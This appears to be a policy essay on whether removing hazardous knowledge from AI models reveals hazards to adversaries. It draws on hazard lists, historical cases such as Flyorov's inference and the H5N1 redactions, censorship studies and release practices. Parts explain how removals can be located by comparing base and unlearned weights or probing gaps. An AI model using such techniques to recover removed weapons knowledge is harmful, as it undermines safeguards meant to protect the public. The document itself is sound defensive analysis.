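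The Chemical Weapons Convention, overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1, the most tightly restricted, has 16 entries in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). Some entries cover a whole family of related chemicals, so they are less specific than the short list suggests. According to the document, the schedules do not define what counts as a chemical weapon. They identify chemicals for inspectors to check, and an unlisted chemical is not necessarily harmless.

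For computer attacks, the nearest equivalent is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do. The American nonprofit MITRE started it in 2013, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It is far more detailed than the other lists. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 edition has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 broad tactics for attacks on organisations' computer networks alone. That edition also added techniques that involve AI.

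### The risks that AI developers name

AI developers' safety frameworks, which describe how a company tests for and responds to severe risks, are much less specific about hazards. But they concern AI directly, and they usually list the same few domains.

The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced these to three, one of which combined biology and chemistry. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* again has four: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and CBRN.

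The same four appear in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that follow the code must always assess them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the code is voluntary and that the EU's AI Office published the final version on July 10, 2025.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the same weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, along with the risks of misaligned models and of AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two levels for chemical and biological weapons: models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons, and models that could replace the few experts able to develop new ones.

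OpenAI ranks its concerns in public. It says it builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is more severe. It explains that nuclear weapons are harder to study because much of the information is classified, and harder to make because the materials are difficult to obtain. A reader learns more about OpenAI's priorities from this passage than from the remark about biology in the gpt-oss model card.

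### Five removals compared with the lists

The table compares the removals described in the last two sections with public sources that existed before each release.

| Release | Removed category | Earlier public sources | Did they match in detail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned WMDP models (2024) | Biology and cybersecurity | Select agents list, ATT&CK, OpenAI's 2023 framework | Domains yes, subtopics partly |
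| Evo 2 (2025) | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | Select agents list | Partly |
| *Deep Ignorance* models (2025) | Biological threats | Select agents list, WMDP | Yes |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material | OpenAI's 2023 framework, EU code | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Cyber-related data and tasks | ATT&CK, EU code | Yes |

Official or expert bodies had already named the domain in all five cases. In three of those cases, the earlier sources were at least as detailed as the developer's disclosure.

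Evo 2's removals only partly match the public lists because no list has an entry for all viruses that infect eukaryotes. The select agents list contains dozens of human and animal viruses, the members of that group most relevant to a weapon.

The WMDP models also match what was already public only in part, but for a different reason. In cybersecurity, *The WMDP Benchmark* organised its questions by the stages of an attack, citing descriptions that go back to 2011, so an informed reader would have recognised the subtopics. In biology, the official lists cover the benchmark's categories for emerging risks only loosely, if at all.

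Five out of five is weak support for the defenders because the test is very easy to pass at the level of domains. Public sources had named all the likely domains by the end of 2023. A test at the level of subtopics would be harder to pass, but only the WMDP team and the Arc Institute disclosed removals in that much detail, and both results are mixed.

### Where the lists fall short

A language model would probably contribute to a weapon mainly by explaining how to do something. The biological and chemical lists mostly name organisms, toxins, chemicals and equipment. The 63 entries on the select agents list show which organisms the US government worries about, but not which laboratory method it would least want a beginner to learn. The Australia Group's controls on genetic material are closer to this kind of knowledge, but they still concern what a gene does, not how to work with it.

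If a developer removed one biological technique, the official lists would therefore probably not contain it. The defenders' first reply is stronger in cybersecurity, where ATT&CK lists hundreds of techniques.

However, MITRE's *Contribute* says that ATT&CK accepts only behaviour seen in real attacks. It excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations, and methods known only from red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a system to test it. If an AI company discovers a new kind of attack while testing its own model, ATT&CK would not include it. A removal based on that discovery could therefore reveal something new even to someone who knew the whole catalogue.

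Official lists also change slowly. The US government calls its review of the select agent list biennial, but work on the latest revision goes back to a 2020 docket, and CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) gives January 16, 2025 as the final rule's effective date. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules changed even less often. Chemistry World reported that the additions of November 2019 were the first since the treaty came into force in 1997. Governments made them after attackers used a nerve agent from an unlisted family against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Peter Wilson told other governments in *94nd session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that controls on that agent began on June 7, 2020, about two years after the attack.

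The danger was public during that delay because the poisoning was reported around the world. If a developer had removed knowledge of that family from a model in 2019, before the family was added to the official schedule, few people would have learned anything from the removal. Critics who point to slow lists therefore also have to show that the press and the scientific literature had not covered the danger. Such a gap in coverage is more likely for a technique that specialists discuss among themselves than for a weapon somebody has used.

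Companies also have private evidence they could base a removal on. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying specific threat pathways for new chemical and biological weapons and share them with policymakers. That amounts to an unpublished hazard list, much like the confidential databases behind some DNA screening. Google says it draws on internal risk taxonomies. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after a few days of internal tests on its forthcoming model Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

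In that case, OpenAI itself announced its conclusion, but only about the domain as a whole. The specific results behind its concern would be far more useful to an attacker. None of the five removals in the table is known to have been based on such results.

### When a removal ranks a public list

A removal that covers only part of a public list can still reveal something. ATT&CK lists 706 techniques and sub-techniques for attacking organisations' networks, too many for an attacker to study equally. If a developer removed knowledge of three, the attacker would have a shortlist. That shortlist might also show where a language model helps most. Governments rank hazards by the damage they could do, so their rankings don't show this.

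How much an observer would learn depends on the ranking that is already public. Suppose a developer removed knowledge of exactly one entry on the select agents list. Before learning which one, an observer thinks it 80% likely (an invented figure) that the entry is in Tier 1, and considers the entries within each group equally likely. The signal would be log₂(15/0.8), or about 4.2 bits, if the entry was one of the 15 in Tier 1, and log₂(48/0.2), or about 7.9 bits, if it was one of the other 48.

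Part of what a developer would reveal by removing knowledge of a top-ranked organism is already public in Tier 1. Removing knowledge of a lower-ranked organism would attract more curiosity, and observers would wonder what the developer's tests had shown. A developer who removes knowledge of the whole list avoids this by not singling out any one organism.

None of the five releases appears to rank a list in this way. Moonshot did not say which kinds of attack its removed data covered, and the *Deep Ignorance* filter did not rank the documents it discarded by how dangerous they were. The defenders' first reply therefore holds for the removals developers have announced. It would not hold if a developer removed only a few items from a long list, because an adversary could benefit from that without finding anything unlisted.

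### What a public base model changes

The second reply is that people can get the removed knowledge from the base model. It applies only to the WMDP models and *Deep Ignorance*, the only two releases in the table with a public base model.

Where the base model is public, the removal withholds little from determined users, who are the people critics worry about. It may still help with everyone else. If a company builds a chatbot on the unlearned version, its customers get a model without the knowledge, and most of them will never look for the original.

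A public base model makes the removal easier to locate, and it can also answer questions about whatever topic the comparison points to. Without one, someone who noticed the gap would need another source to learn about the topic. A public base model can therefore raise H, the harm that follows if an adversary acts on the signal, as well as lower B, the harm that the removal prevents.

Whether a public base model matters depends on whether the removal repeats a public list. If it does, comparing the versions tells an adversary nothing new, and the base model was available anyway. Most research releases are like this, so they do little harm but also keep little knowledge from anyone. If the removal is surprising, the public base model makes things worse for defenders, because the developer has revealed a concern and left online a model that could help an adversary pursue it.

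### What a release adds to other sources

Few people depend on one model for information, so the fair comparison is with everything else they could use. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference marginal risk: the risk that open weights add to closed models and older technology such as search engines. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their framework in six steps:

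1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Judge how hard it is to defend against that risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues designed the framework to assess what models can do, but it also works for assessing what a removal reveals. The threat is a fairly skilled person who notices that a model lacks knowledge of one subtopic and decides to pursue it. The existing risk is that the same person would have found the subtopic anyway on a hazard list, in the news or through a search engine. Both of the defenders' replies concern existing risk, the framework's second step. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar pattern in the wider debate, where people disagreed partly because they had examined different steps under different assumptions.

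The third step partly supports each side. Governments base export controls and laboratory rules on their lists, so someone led to a listed organism by a removal still has to get past those controls. Unlisted hazards have fewer official defences, and adding one to an official list can take years. The removals that reveal the most are therefore also the most likely to point to hazards with few defences.

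The argument lacks data for its fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models, even for well-studied threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reported that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. No one seems to have systematically compared what a removal reveals with what was already public.

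### How much a removal withholds now

Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. OpenAI considers whether a model gives novices meaningfully more help with biological and chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. Anthropic suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023 when applying its threshold on new weapons. Google considers what other public models can do now, and says releasing another probably adds little risk if they are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

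A removal keeps its value against a 2021 baseline however many unfiltered models other companies release, but by Google's comparison it loses value with each one. Google's approach better describes what a release changes on the day it comes out. However, developers could use it to argue that others will publish anyway, an excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe reject. Google acknowledges that some safeguards achieve much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

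Unfiltered open models have become strong substitutes. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open models were six to 12 months behind the closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months. Casper and colleagues also report that people have altered thousands of open language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

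An older or weaker model isn't a complete substitute for a stronger one, even if it contains the same facts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025, as a case where better reasoning made misuse more practical. Removing hazardous knowledge from a model that reasons better than any other open model could therefore still hinder attackers, at least until someone releases an unfiltered model of similar ability. On the estimates above, a closed-model company that released its best model with the knowledge removed might delay attackers by several months to a year. The delay was probably close to zero for gpt-oss in biology, where it was barely ahead of existing open models.

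Once people have learned that a developer considered a subtopic dangerous, they still know it after other models have caught up, although that information becomes less valuable if the subtopic later appears on an official list.

Removals also differ in how well they work. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering out a whole field of science can give a model lasting protection, while filtering out a niche topic does not. They add that OpenAI researchers found one implementation of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, so breadth alone doesn't guarantee success. If narrow removals don't last, a developer privately concerned about one technique would gain little from removing only that technique, because the knowledge would probably be easy to restore and no public list would explain why it was missing.

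## Historical cases and censorship studies on whether people act on visible removal

The critics' third claim is that adversaries notice a removal and act on it. The closest evidence on this comes from three episodes in the history of weapons research and from studies of internet censorship.

People can learn that a subject is dangerous by noticing that material they expected to find is missing without explanation, or by being openly warned. A developer who removes knowledge without mentioning it leaves only the gap for people to notice, while OpenAI, Moonshot and the Arc Institute also gave a warning by announcing the removal.

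### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

Physicists published freely on nuclear fission after its discovery in late 1938, until American and British scientists began withholding their results, mainly to keep them from Germany. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet nuclear physicist then serving in the Red Army, looked through some recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. Scientific Russia's short biography *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union resume its research and build a bomb.

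Nobody had warned Flyorov, so he acted only on the absence of American publications. Few people could have interpreted that absence as he did, because he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, and American physicists had published nothing in reply. Ptak, a bookseller who blogs about the history of science, quotes a recollection by Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's leader, that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

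Flyorov's inference was strong because an important discovery normally draws replies. Suppose he had put the chance of a secret American programme at 25%, and thought total silence ten times as likely if there was one. His estimate should then have risen to about 77%. Gaps in a language model are more ambiguous, since models have many accidental weaknesses. If a gap is only twice as likely when a developer made it deliberately, an observer who starts at 25% should end at 40%. (All these figures are invented.)

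Flyorov learned from the missing papers that other governments probably thought a bomb practical enough to justify secrecy. Their absence didn't give him the idea of a nuclear weapon. In *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*, Maslov (1941) had already urged the Soviet defence commissar to start military work, basing his case on research papers that had mostly appeared abroad.

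The Soviet Union did build an atomic bomb, but Flyorov's letter may have had little to do with it. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, describes how Soviet spies reported soon after June 1941 that Britain and the United States were launching massive efforts to build a bomb, which led the Kremlin to take a greater interest in its own nuclear scientists. Even Scientific Russia says the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western work. So the case is good evidence that an expert can interpret a gap correctly, but not that a government will act on one without confirmation.

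Withholding the papers may still have been worthwhile. It was mainly meant to keep results from Germany, which never built a bomb, though the missing papers were far from the only reason.

### The memo from Kabul

After the Taliban fell in 2001, *The Wall Street Journal* obtained a computer that al-Qaeda's leaders had used in Kabul. It held a letter of April 15, 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second-in-command, to its military commander, Mohammed Atef. The Combating Terrorism Center (2010) at West Point printed part of the letter. Al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had noticed certain weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", through repeated warnings that people could make them without much difficulty from materials that were easy to get. The journalist Peter Bergen, who quotes the same passage, explains that the weapons were chemical and biological.

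This letter is the critics' best evidence, because in it a real adversary describes how other people's fears influenced him. But he was responding to a warning he had heard many times, and the letter mentions no missing papers or attempts at secrecy.

The warning also revealed more than removing a subject from a model would. Al-Zawahiri had learned that his enemies feared these weapons and thought them easy to make. A developer who removes a subject reveals a similar fear, and perhaps hints that the model could have helped, but doesn't say that the rest of the work is easy.

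Al-Zawahiri was also already looking for weapons, and had read most of a book on the subject by the time he wrote. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* says al-Qaeda set up its biological programme around 1999, and suggests that frustration with a stalled nuclear programme may have been a reason. The warnings therefore seem to have redirected an existing search, which is how Bostrom expected an attention hazard to work.

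Al-Zawahiri and Atef began their programme the next month, after studying Western biomedical books and publications. Their budget was only $2,000 to $4,000, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. The group later experimented with several biological agents but carried out no known biological attack.

A model without this knowledge would not have stopped al-Zawahiri from noticing the subject. It might have hindered what he did next, because he and Atef had to learn from published sources. People usually cite the memo only to show the harm a signal can do, but it also shows why someone who has received the signal might still want a model that has the knowledge.

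### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams with US government funding reported that they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted the other to *Nature*. The government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the papers should appear in full.

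On December 20 the government announced the board's recommendation that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints this statement along with the board members' explanation that they wanted to alert the world to a natural threat without helping anybody create it. They called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. The board combined a public warning with silence about the details, much as a developer does when it announces that it has removed virology from a model.

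But anyone who followed influenza research closely could have known the main result well before the board asked for cuts. *Science versus Spin* (Sandman, 2012), a critical account of how Fouchier presented his work, notes that he had described the result at a conference in Malta on September 12, 2011. Two science magazines and the conference newspaper covered the talk. In November he told a reporter that his creation was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

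The dispute then made the papers famous. In *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered*, Waters quotes board member Michael Osterholm calling them the "two most famous unpublished manuscripts in modern science history". It is hard to say how much the board contributed to that fame, since Fouchier had been seeking publicity himself.

The attempt at redaction lasted only a few months. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened 22 experts, who favoured full publication (Butler, *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*). The NSABB met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The US government agreed on April 20 (Akst, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*). Kawaoka's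 paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June.

An adversary who had waited would have got the details along with months of expert argument about why they mattered, which is the danger of late secrecy that Lewis and colleagues describe. But the board didn't cite the attention the papers had drawn as a reason for changing its mind. The majority now believed that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the data might help health agencies track the virus, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters still thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone do harm.

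The dissenters worried about defenders' attention, warning that health agencies might concentrate on the mutations in the papers and overlook others that were more likely to arise in nature. Removing knowledge from a model could mislead defenders in the same way if they treated one developer's concern as a guide to which threat was most likely.

The publicly visible reactions came from scientists and governments. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in some of their experiments, which they later extended until January 2013. The American government also adopted a new policy on risky research, under which only ten studies needed extra review, seven of them on influenza (Greenfieldboyce, 2012). There is no public record of anyone using the papers to make a weapon, though a failed or abandoned attempt could easily have stayed secret.

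The board had to decide without evidence about how adversaries would respond. Casadevall and Shenk (2012) wrote in an editorial at the time, *The H5N1 Manuscript Redaction Controversy*, that many arguments on both sides were largely opinion, judgement and conjecture. One of their examples was how much the information was worth to health agencies and to terrorists. Casadevall was a member of the board.

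### What millions of people did when China blocked Instagram

Censorship studies can supply the numbers that these cases lack. On September 29, 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) measured the response with a sample of about 419,000 posts tagged with locations in mainland China.

An average of 6,368 people in the sample posted each day before the Instagram block, and 3,376 (53% as many) did afterwards. The block therefore worked on nearly half of Instagram's users, and it attracted no wave of new ones. Hobbs and Roberts conclude that there was no Streisand effect.

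The block did have another consequence, which they call a gateway effect. To stay on Instagram, people had to install a virtual private network (VPN), which gets around the block by sending traffic through another country. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth in China's iPhone download rankings. With a VPN, people could also open other sites that China blocked, and many did. The number of new Twitter accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block. Twitter use didn't jump in Hong Kong, where Instagram remained available, so the protests alone are unlikely to explain the change.

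Most of these people weren't looking for forbidden information. Nearly 80% of the accounts that new users first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. But some became interested in politics after joining. Among the people who discussed the dissident Liu Xiaobo's death in 2017, about three times as many had joined Twitter in the week after the block as in a normal week of 2014. About six times the usual number of people had joined that week, so these newcomers were roughly half as likely as other users to take part.

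Something similar could happen with language models. A biologist who relied on a model might find that an update had removed some of its knowledge of virology, switch to an unfiltered model and stay with it. The biologist would then have access to everything else that the first developer had removed. This would weaken the developer's safeguards in general, but it wouldn't show that the missing subject had become more attractive.

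### Beijing students who got free access

Unlike the Instagram users, who already wanted what they lost, the people Chen and Yang (2019) studied in *The Impact of Media Censorship* were not already in the habit of using blocked sites. Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing and set aside the 331 who already had tools for evading censorship. They gave a random two thirds of the rest free, fast access to the uncensored internet for 18 months and recorded which foreign sites those students visited.

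In a 2018 draft of the paper, Chen and Yang report that only 55% of the students who received access alone ever activated it, while 86% of students who won a free subscription to a video service activated it within a week. Among the students who used the access regularly, fewer than 5% often read foreign news. They spent most of their recorded time on foreign sites using other services, such as Google and YouTube.

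Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and explained that those sites covered sensitive events differently, but this had little effect. For the next two months they ran four quizzes, each of which paid $2.50 to students who found the answer on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. Students who had activated their access then spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site, and the increase largely persisted after the payments stopped. When the free access ran out, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

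Yang told the American Economic Association that "We need to tell people where to look," which is what critics of visible removal fear developers are doing for adversaries. But in the experiment, telling students where to look changed very little until a small payment persuaded them to go there. A signal about a hazardous subject comes with no such payment, and following it up takes far more effort than opening a newspaper's website.

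One observation in the draft does resemble the Streisand effect. In April 2016, some of the students realised that China had blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of the country's leaders, and they spent significantly more time on the magazine's site. The critics can fairly cite this, since the students were reacting to the censorship of one identifiable source. But the coverage itself may have interested them, and Chen and Yang did not randomly choose who learned of the block.

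The 331 students whom Chen and Yang set aside had already paid for ways around the censorship, and at the start of the study they valued uncensored access 70% more highly than the others did. The students most eager for blocked material had found it without waiting for a signal. The same may be true of adversaries who have already searched the hazard lists.

### Pages that Google stopped showing

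The closest parallel to comparing two versions of a model comes from European privacy law. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that people can ask search engines to leave certain pages out of the results for their names. The pages stay online, and other searches still find them. Google tells the website which page it has delisted but not who asked. Several British news organisations published lists of their delisted pages, in protest or for transparency.

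Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016), in *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, collected 283 of these pages. By checking which names made a page vanish from the search results, they identified 80 people who had asked for the removal of 103 pages. They then searched 4,164 articles from the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo* for delistings that nobody had republished, and found two. They conjecture that an attacker who got around Google's limits on automated searches might find 30% to 40% of delisted media pages across the European Union.

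So outsiders could often see the removal, which is the critics' first claim. To test whether the public paid attention, the team compared how often people searched for or tweeted each requester's name in the 60 days before and after a newspaper or broadcaster republished the link.

| Source of data | People with data | Attention rose | Attention fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 22 | 10 | 12 |
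| Twitter posts | 44 | 20 | 24 |

There was no general Streisand effect, even though news organisations had pointed readers to the pages, and the results were much like what chance would produce. A few people may have experienced the effect. The largest rise on Twitter was about 31-fold, while the largest fall was about sixfold. Xue and colleagues say these surges could be real or random noise.

The test had two weaknesses that could have hidden an effect. Google had no usable search data for 58 of the 80 people, probably because most of the 58 were too obscure. The news organisations also published only links, so a reader had to open an article and work out which person in it had complained. The team suspects that publishing the names would have had a much stronger effect. Similarly, a list of removed subtopics would probably attract more attention than a gap people have to find themselves.

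### When removal backfires

The studies suggest that whether a removal backfires depends on the circumstances. Hobbs and Roberts expect their gateway effect to be strongest when censorship is sudden, people have no good substitute and they are unlikely to be punished. The Chinese government slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely, which may have given people time to gradually stop using it.

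By this reasoning, a new model that was never able to answer questions about a subject should cause little reaction, because nobody is used to asking it about that subject. An update that removes that ability is more sudden, but someone who runs an open-weight model can keep the old copy, which is a perfect substitute. Users of a closed model can't, so they have more reason to look elsewhere after an update.

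Easy substitutes make ordinary users less likely to learn to evade safeguards, but they also make it easier for anyone who has noticed the missing subject to pursue it. The picture of Barbra Streisand's house spread because anyone could open it in a moment. Someone curious about a subject missing from an unlearned model may be able to get an answer almost as easily from a public base model.

Existing demand matters in every study. The people who kept using Instagram had received the most likes and comments there. In Beijing, students who had never read foreign news didn't start just because they could. A removal is less likely to make someone want a weapon than to influence an adversary who, like al-Qaeda's leaders, already wants one but is undecided about which kind.

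People also have to notice a removal before they can act on it. In an interview on the website of Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, Roberts says that visible censorship can draw people towards banned information because it signals that a government has something to hide. Less visible obstacles work better because internet users are mostly impatient, so making some information slightly harder to reach can greatly change what they read.

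An unannounced removal from a model is an obstacle of this kind for most users. Someone who gets a vague answer about virology will probably ask another question or try another model, without wondering whether the developer intended the gap. That would change if a journalist or researcher publicly described the gap.

### Famous failures and forgotten successes

Anyone who judges removals by the cases they can remember will overestimate how often they backfire. Suppose that people attempt 10,000 removals and 1% of them backfire. If the public hears about nine in ten of the failures but only one in a thousand of the others, it will know of 90 failures and about ten successes. Removals will seem to fail 90% of the time. (The figures are again invented, but the direction of the error isn't.)

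The right to be forgotten illustrates the problem. Mario Costeja González, who won the case that established it, is known around the world for the old debts he wanted search engines to stop showing, but many other people have made similar requests. *Three years of the Right to be Forgotten* (2018) examined 2.4 million web addresses that Europeans had asked Google to delist over about three and a half years. By May 2016, when Xue and colleagues wrote, Google had received requests for about 1.5 million addresses and had delisted roughly 43% of them, or about 645,000. The 283 pages in their study were equivalent to about one in 2,300 of those delisted addresses.

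Those 283 pages were also much more exposed than a typical delisted page, because news organisations had deliberately drawn attention to them. If the people who requested their delisting had at most an even chance of attracting more attention, the hundreds of thousands whose pages nobody republished probably attracted less.

The three historical cases are subject to a similar selection effect. Historians remember Flyorov because he was right and because the Soviet Union later built a bomb. Physicists who noticed a gap in the journals and drew the wrong conclusion, or who saw nothing odd, did not become historical cases.

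With weapons, however, selection can also hide cases. When an attempt to remove an embarrassing web page backfires, it does so in public, because the harm is publicity. An adversary who got an idea from a gap in a model would have strong reason to keep quiet. Al-Zawahiri's letter became public only because a war drove its owners out of Kabul and a newspaper happened to get their computer. Other groups may have had the same thought and left no trace. The absence of known cases is therefore much less reassuring for weapons than it would be for privacy.

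### Internet users as stand-ins for weapons seekers

None of the censorship studies included anyone who wanted a weapon. Such people differ from the studies' subjects in some ways that would make them more likely to act on visible removal and in others that would make them less likely.

Weapons seekers are much more motivated than the students in Beijing, so the finding that most people ignore available information probably doesn't apply to them. Small obstacles also deter them less reliably. But they face severe punishment, which Hobbs and Roberts expect to weaken any gateway effect. Acting on the signal is also far harder for them. A student could satisfy a passing interest in foreign news in a few minutes, while al-Qaeda's leaders read books, set up a programme and still carried out no known biological attack.

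The studies are also too small to detect very rare responses. Chen and Yang gave 313 students access without encouragement. Even if none of them had read foreign news, the true rate could have been as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. Far fewer than 1% of people seek biological weapons, so an average over students or Instagram users could easily miss their response.

A low rate of response among individuals doesn't guarantee that nobody will respond. If *n* capable adversaries examine a release, and each independently has a probability *a* of acting on what it reveals, the chance that at least one of them acts is

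p₃ = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

With *a* at 1%, p₃ is about 10% for ten adversaries and 63% for 100. Critics can therefore worry about removals even if they accept that nearly everybody ignores them. But they would need to believe that many capable adversaries study released models, and the historical cases give no reason to assume that. Flyorov was reading journals in his own field, and al-Zawahiri was responding to warnings that were hard to miss.

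The value of *a* is probably highest in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". Al-Qaeda may have been close to it in 1999. It had money, determination and some scientific reading, but had not settled on a weapon. Such a group would learn far more from a public explanation of which subtopic was missing and why than from the weights alone.

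## Release practices that limit the signal, and what they cost

A developer can limit what adversaries learn by saying less about the knowledge it removed from a model or by changing the removal. Saying less withholds information from people who rely on the announcement, but it doesn't stop anyone from finding the gaps by testing the weights. Changing the removal can leave both groups uncertain about what the developer considers hazardous, but it usually has greater drawbacks.

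No one has measured how adversaries respond to any of these practices, so the evidence mostly concerns what outsiders can detect.

| Practice | What it can hide | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Naming only the domain | Subtopics and items, from people who read only the announcement | Outsiders cannot tell what the developer removed |
| Gating the forget set | Items | Slower research |
| Giving full details only to auditors | Subtopics and items, from everyone else | The public has to trust the auditors |
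| Removing a wider area | The subtopic or item that prompted the removal | Lost harmless knowledge |
| Following a shared public list | The developer's own views, at every level | Unlisted hazards stay in the model |
| Filtering before training | Traces that help to locate subtopics and items | Mistakes are expensive to fix |
| Avoiding paired releases and single-topic updates | Subtopics and items that a comparison would isolate | Researchers lose comparisons, and removals come later |

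### Saying less about the removal

Naming only the domain has the fewest drawbacks and is probably the most useful practice. OpenAI and Moonshot both did it, and a well-informed reader would have learned almost nothing new from their announcements. Al-Zawahiri was responding to public warnings, and the only people known to have compared model weights are researchers. Many more potential attackers therefore probably see an announcement than find the gap in a model's knowledge.

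Even if the announcement is vague, anyone can download the model and test it on one subtopic after another. A vague announcement also gives other researchers less information. Casper and colleagues report that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much compute the filtering used, which makes it hard to compare cases where filtering worked with cases where it failed. Developers could publish both figures without naming a subtopic.

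Gating the forget set hides individual items, as with the WMDP papers and the documents withheld from *Deep Ignorance*. Review times vary. SecureBio's form suggests that applicants hear back within a day, while Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who want to use restricted keywords or sequences on its platform, allows up to 30 days for review. A longer review gives staff time to check who is applying, but a month is a serious delay for a student with one term to finish a project. Biohub can also cut off a user who misbehaves, but someone who has received a forget set can keep a copy.

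Developers can give the full details to a few vetted auditors and nobody else. An auditor could check that the forget set matches the announced domain and that the developer didn't add unrelated subjects. To prove later that it showed the auditors the real list, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list on the day of release. The fingerprint would not reveal the entries, but it would no longer match if somebody changed one. (The developer would have to add random text to the list first, so that outsiders couldn't use the fingerprint to confirm a guess.)

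### Removing more, or removing what everyone removes

A developer worried about one subtopic can remove its neighbours as well, much as the Arc Institute left out every virus that infects eukaryotes. In the earlier illustration, the surprising subtopic could have been any of 991. If the developer removes *m* unlisted subtopics and only one of them prompted the removal, an observer who finds all *m* gaps learns

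signal = log₂(991 / *m*)

The developer has to double the number of subtopics it removes to reduce the signal by one bit. Removing 31 subtopics instead of one reduces the signal from about 10 bits to 5. Reducing it to one bit would mean removing 496, or half of biology. A developer can therefore hide part of the signal with an acceptable loss of knowledge, but not all of it.

The formula also assumes that all the gaps look equally suspicious. Removing tulip breeding as a decoy would hide nothing, because nobody would take it for a weapons concern. The most effective decoys are neighbouring subtopics that might worry a specialist, but these are also the ones that medical researchers are likely to need.

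Wider removals also seem to last better than narrow ones, so breadth can strengthen the safeguard as well as hide its target.

To reduce the burden on legitimate users, *The WMDP Benchmark* proposed letting approved people, such as virologists and security professionals, use an unrestricted model on the developer's servers. That would suit a company that already hosts models for users, but a university group that only publishes weights would have to build the service.

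Following a shared public list hides a developer's private views. It also prevents people who find a subject missing from one model from getting it from another. Companies that sell synthetic DNA have this problem when they each keep their own list, since a customer whose order one company refuses can try another.

The drawback is that hazards missing from the list stay in every model unless a developer removes them anyway, which draws attention to them.

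### Filtering early

Filtering the training data leaves no traces of unlearning and usually no base model. It can also take little compute; the filter that O'Brien and colleagues used took less than 1% of what was needed to train the model.

But the developer has to choose what to filter before it can test the finished model. Casper and colleagues warn that errors may appear only at the end of a long training run, and that fixing them may require retraining from scratch. Filtering is therefore well suited to hazards already on public lists, but poorly suited to surprising ones that a developer discovers by testing its own model. In those cases, developers are most tempted to use unlearning, and the traces reveal the most.

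### Confusion instead of absence

The FUMA study, in which Mou and colleagues identified single forgotten questions from a model's weights, ends with advice on leaving fewer traces. They found that more thorough unlearning made the forgotten question easier to identify, and its lead over the runner-up grew more than sixfold as training continued. They caution that this trade-off may not apply to every unlearning method. They also say that adapters make the problem worse.

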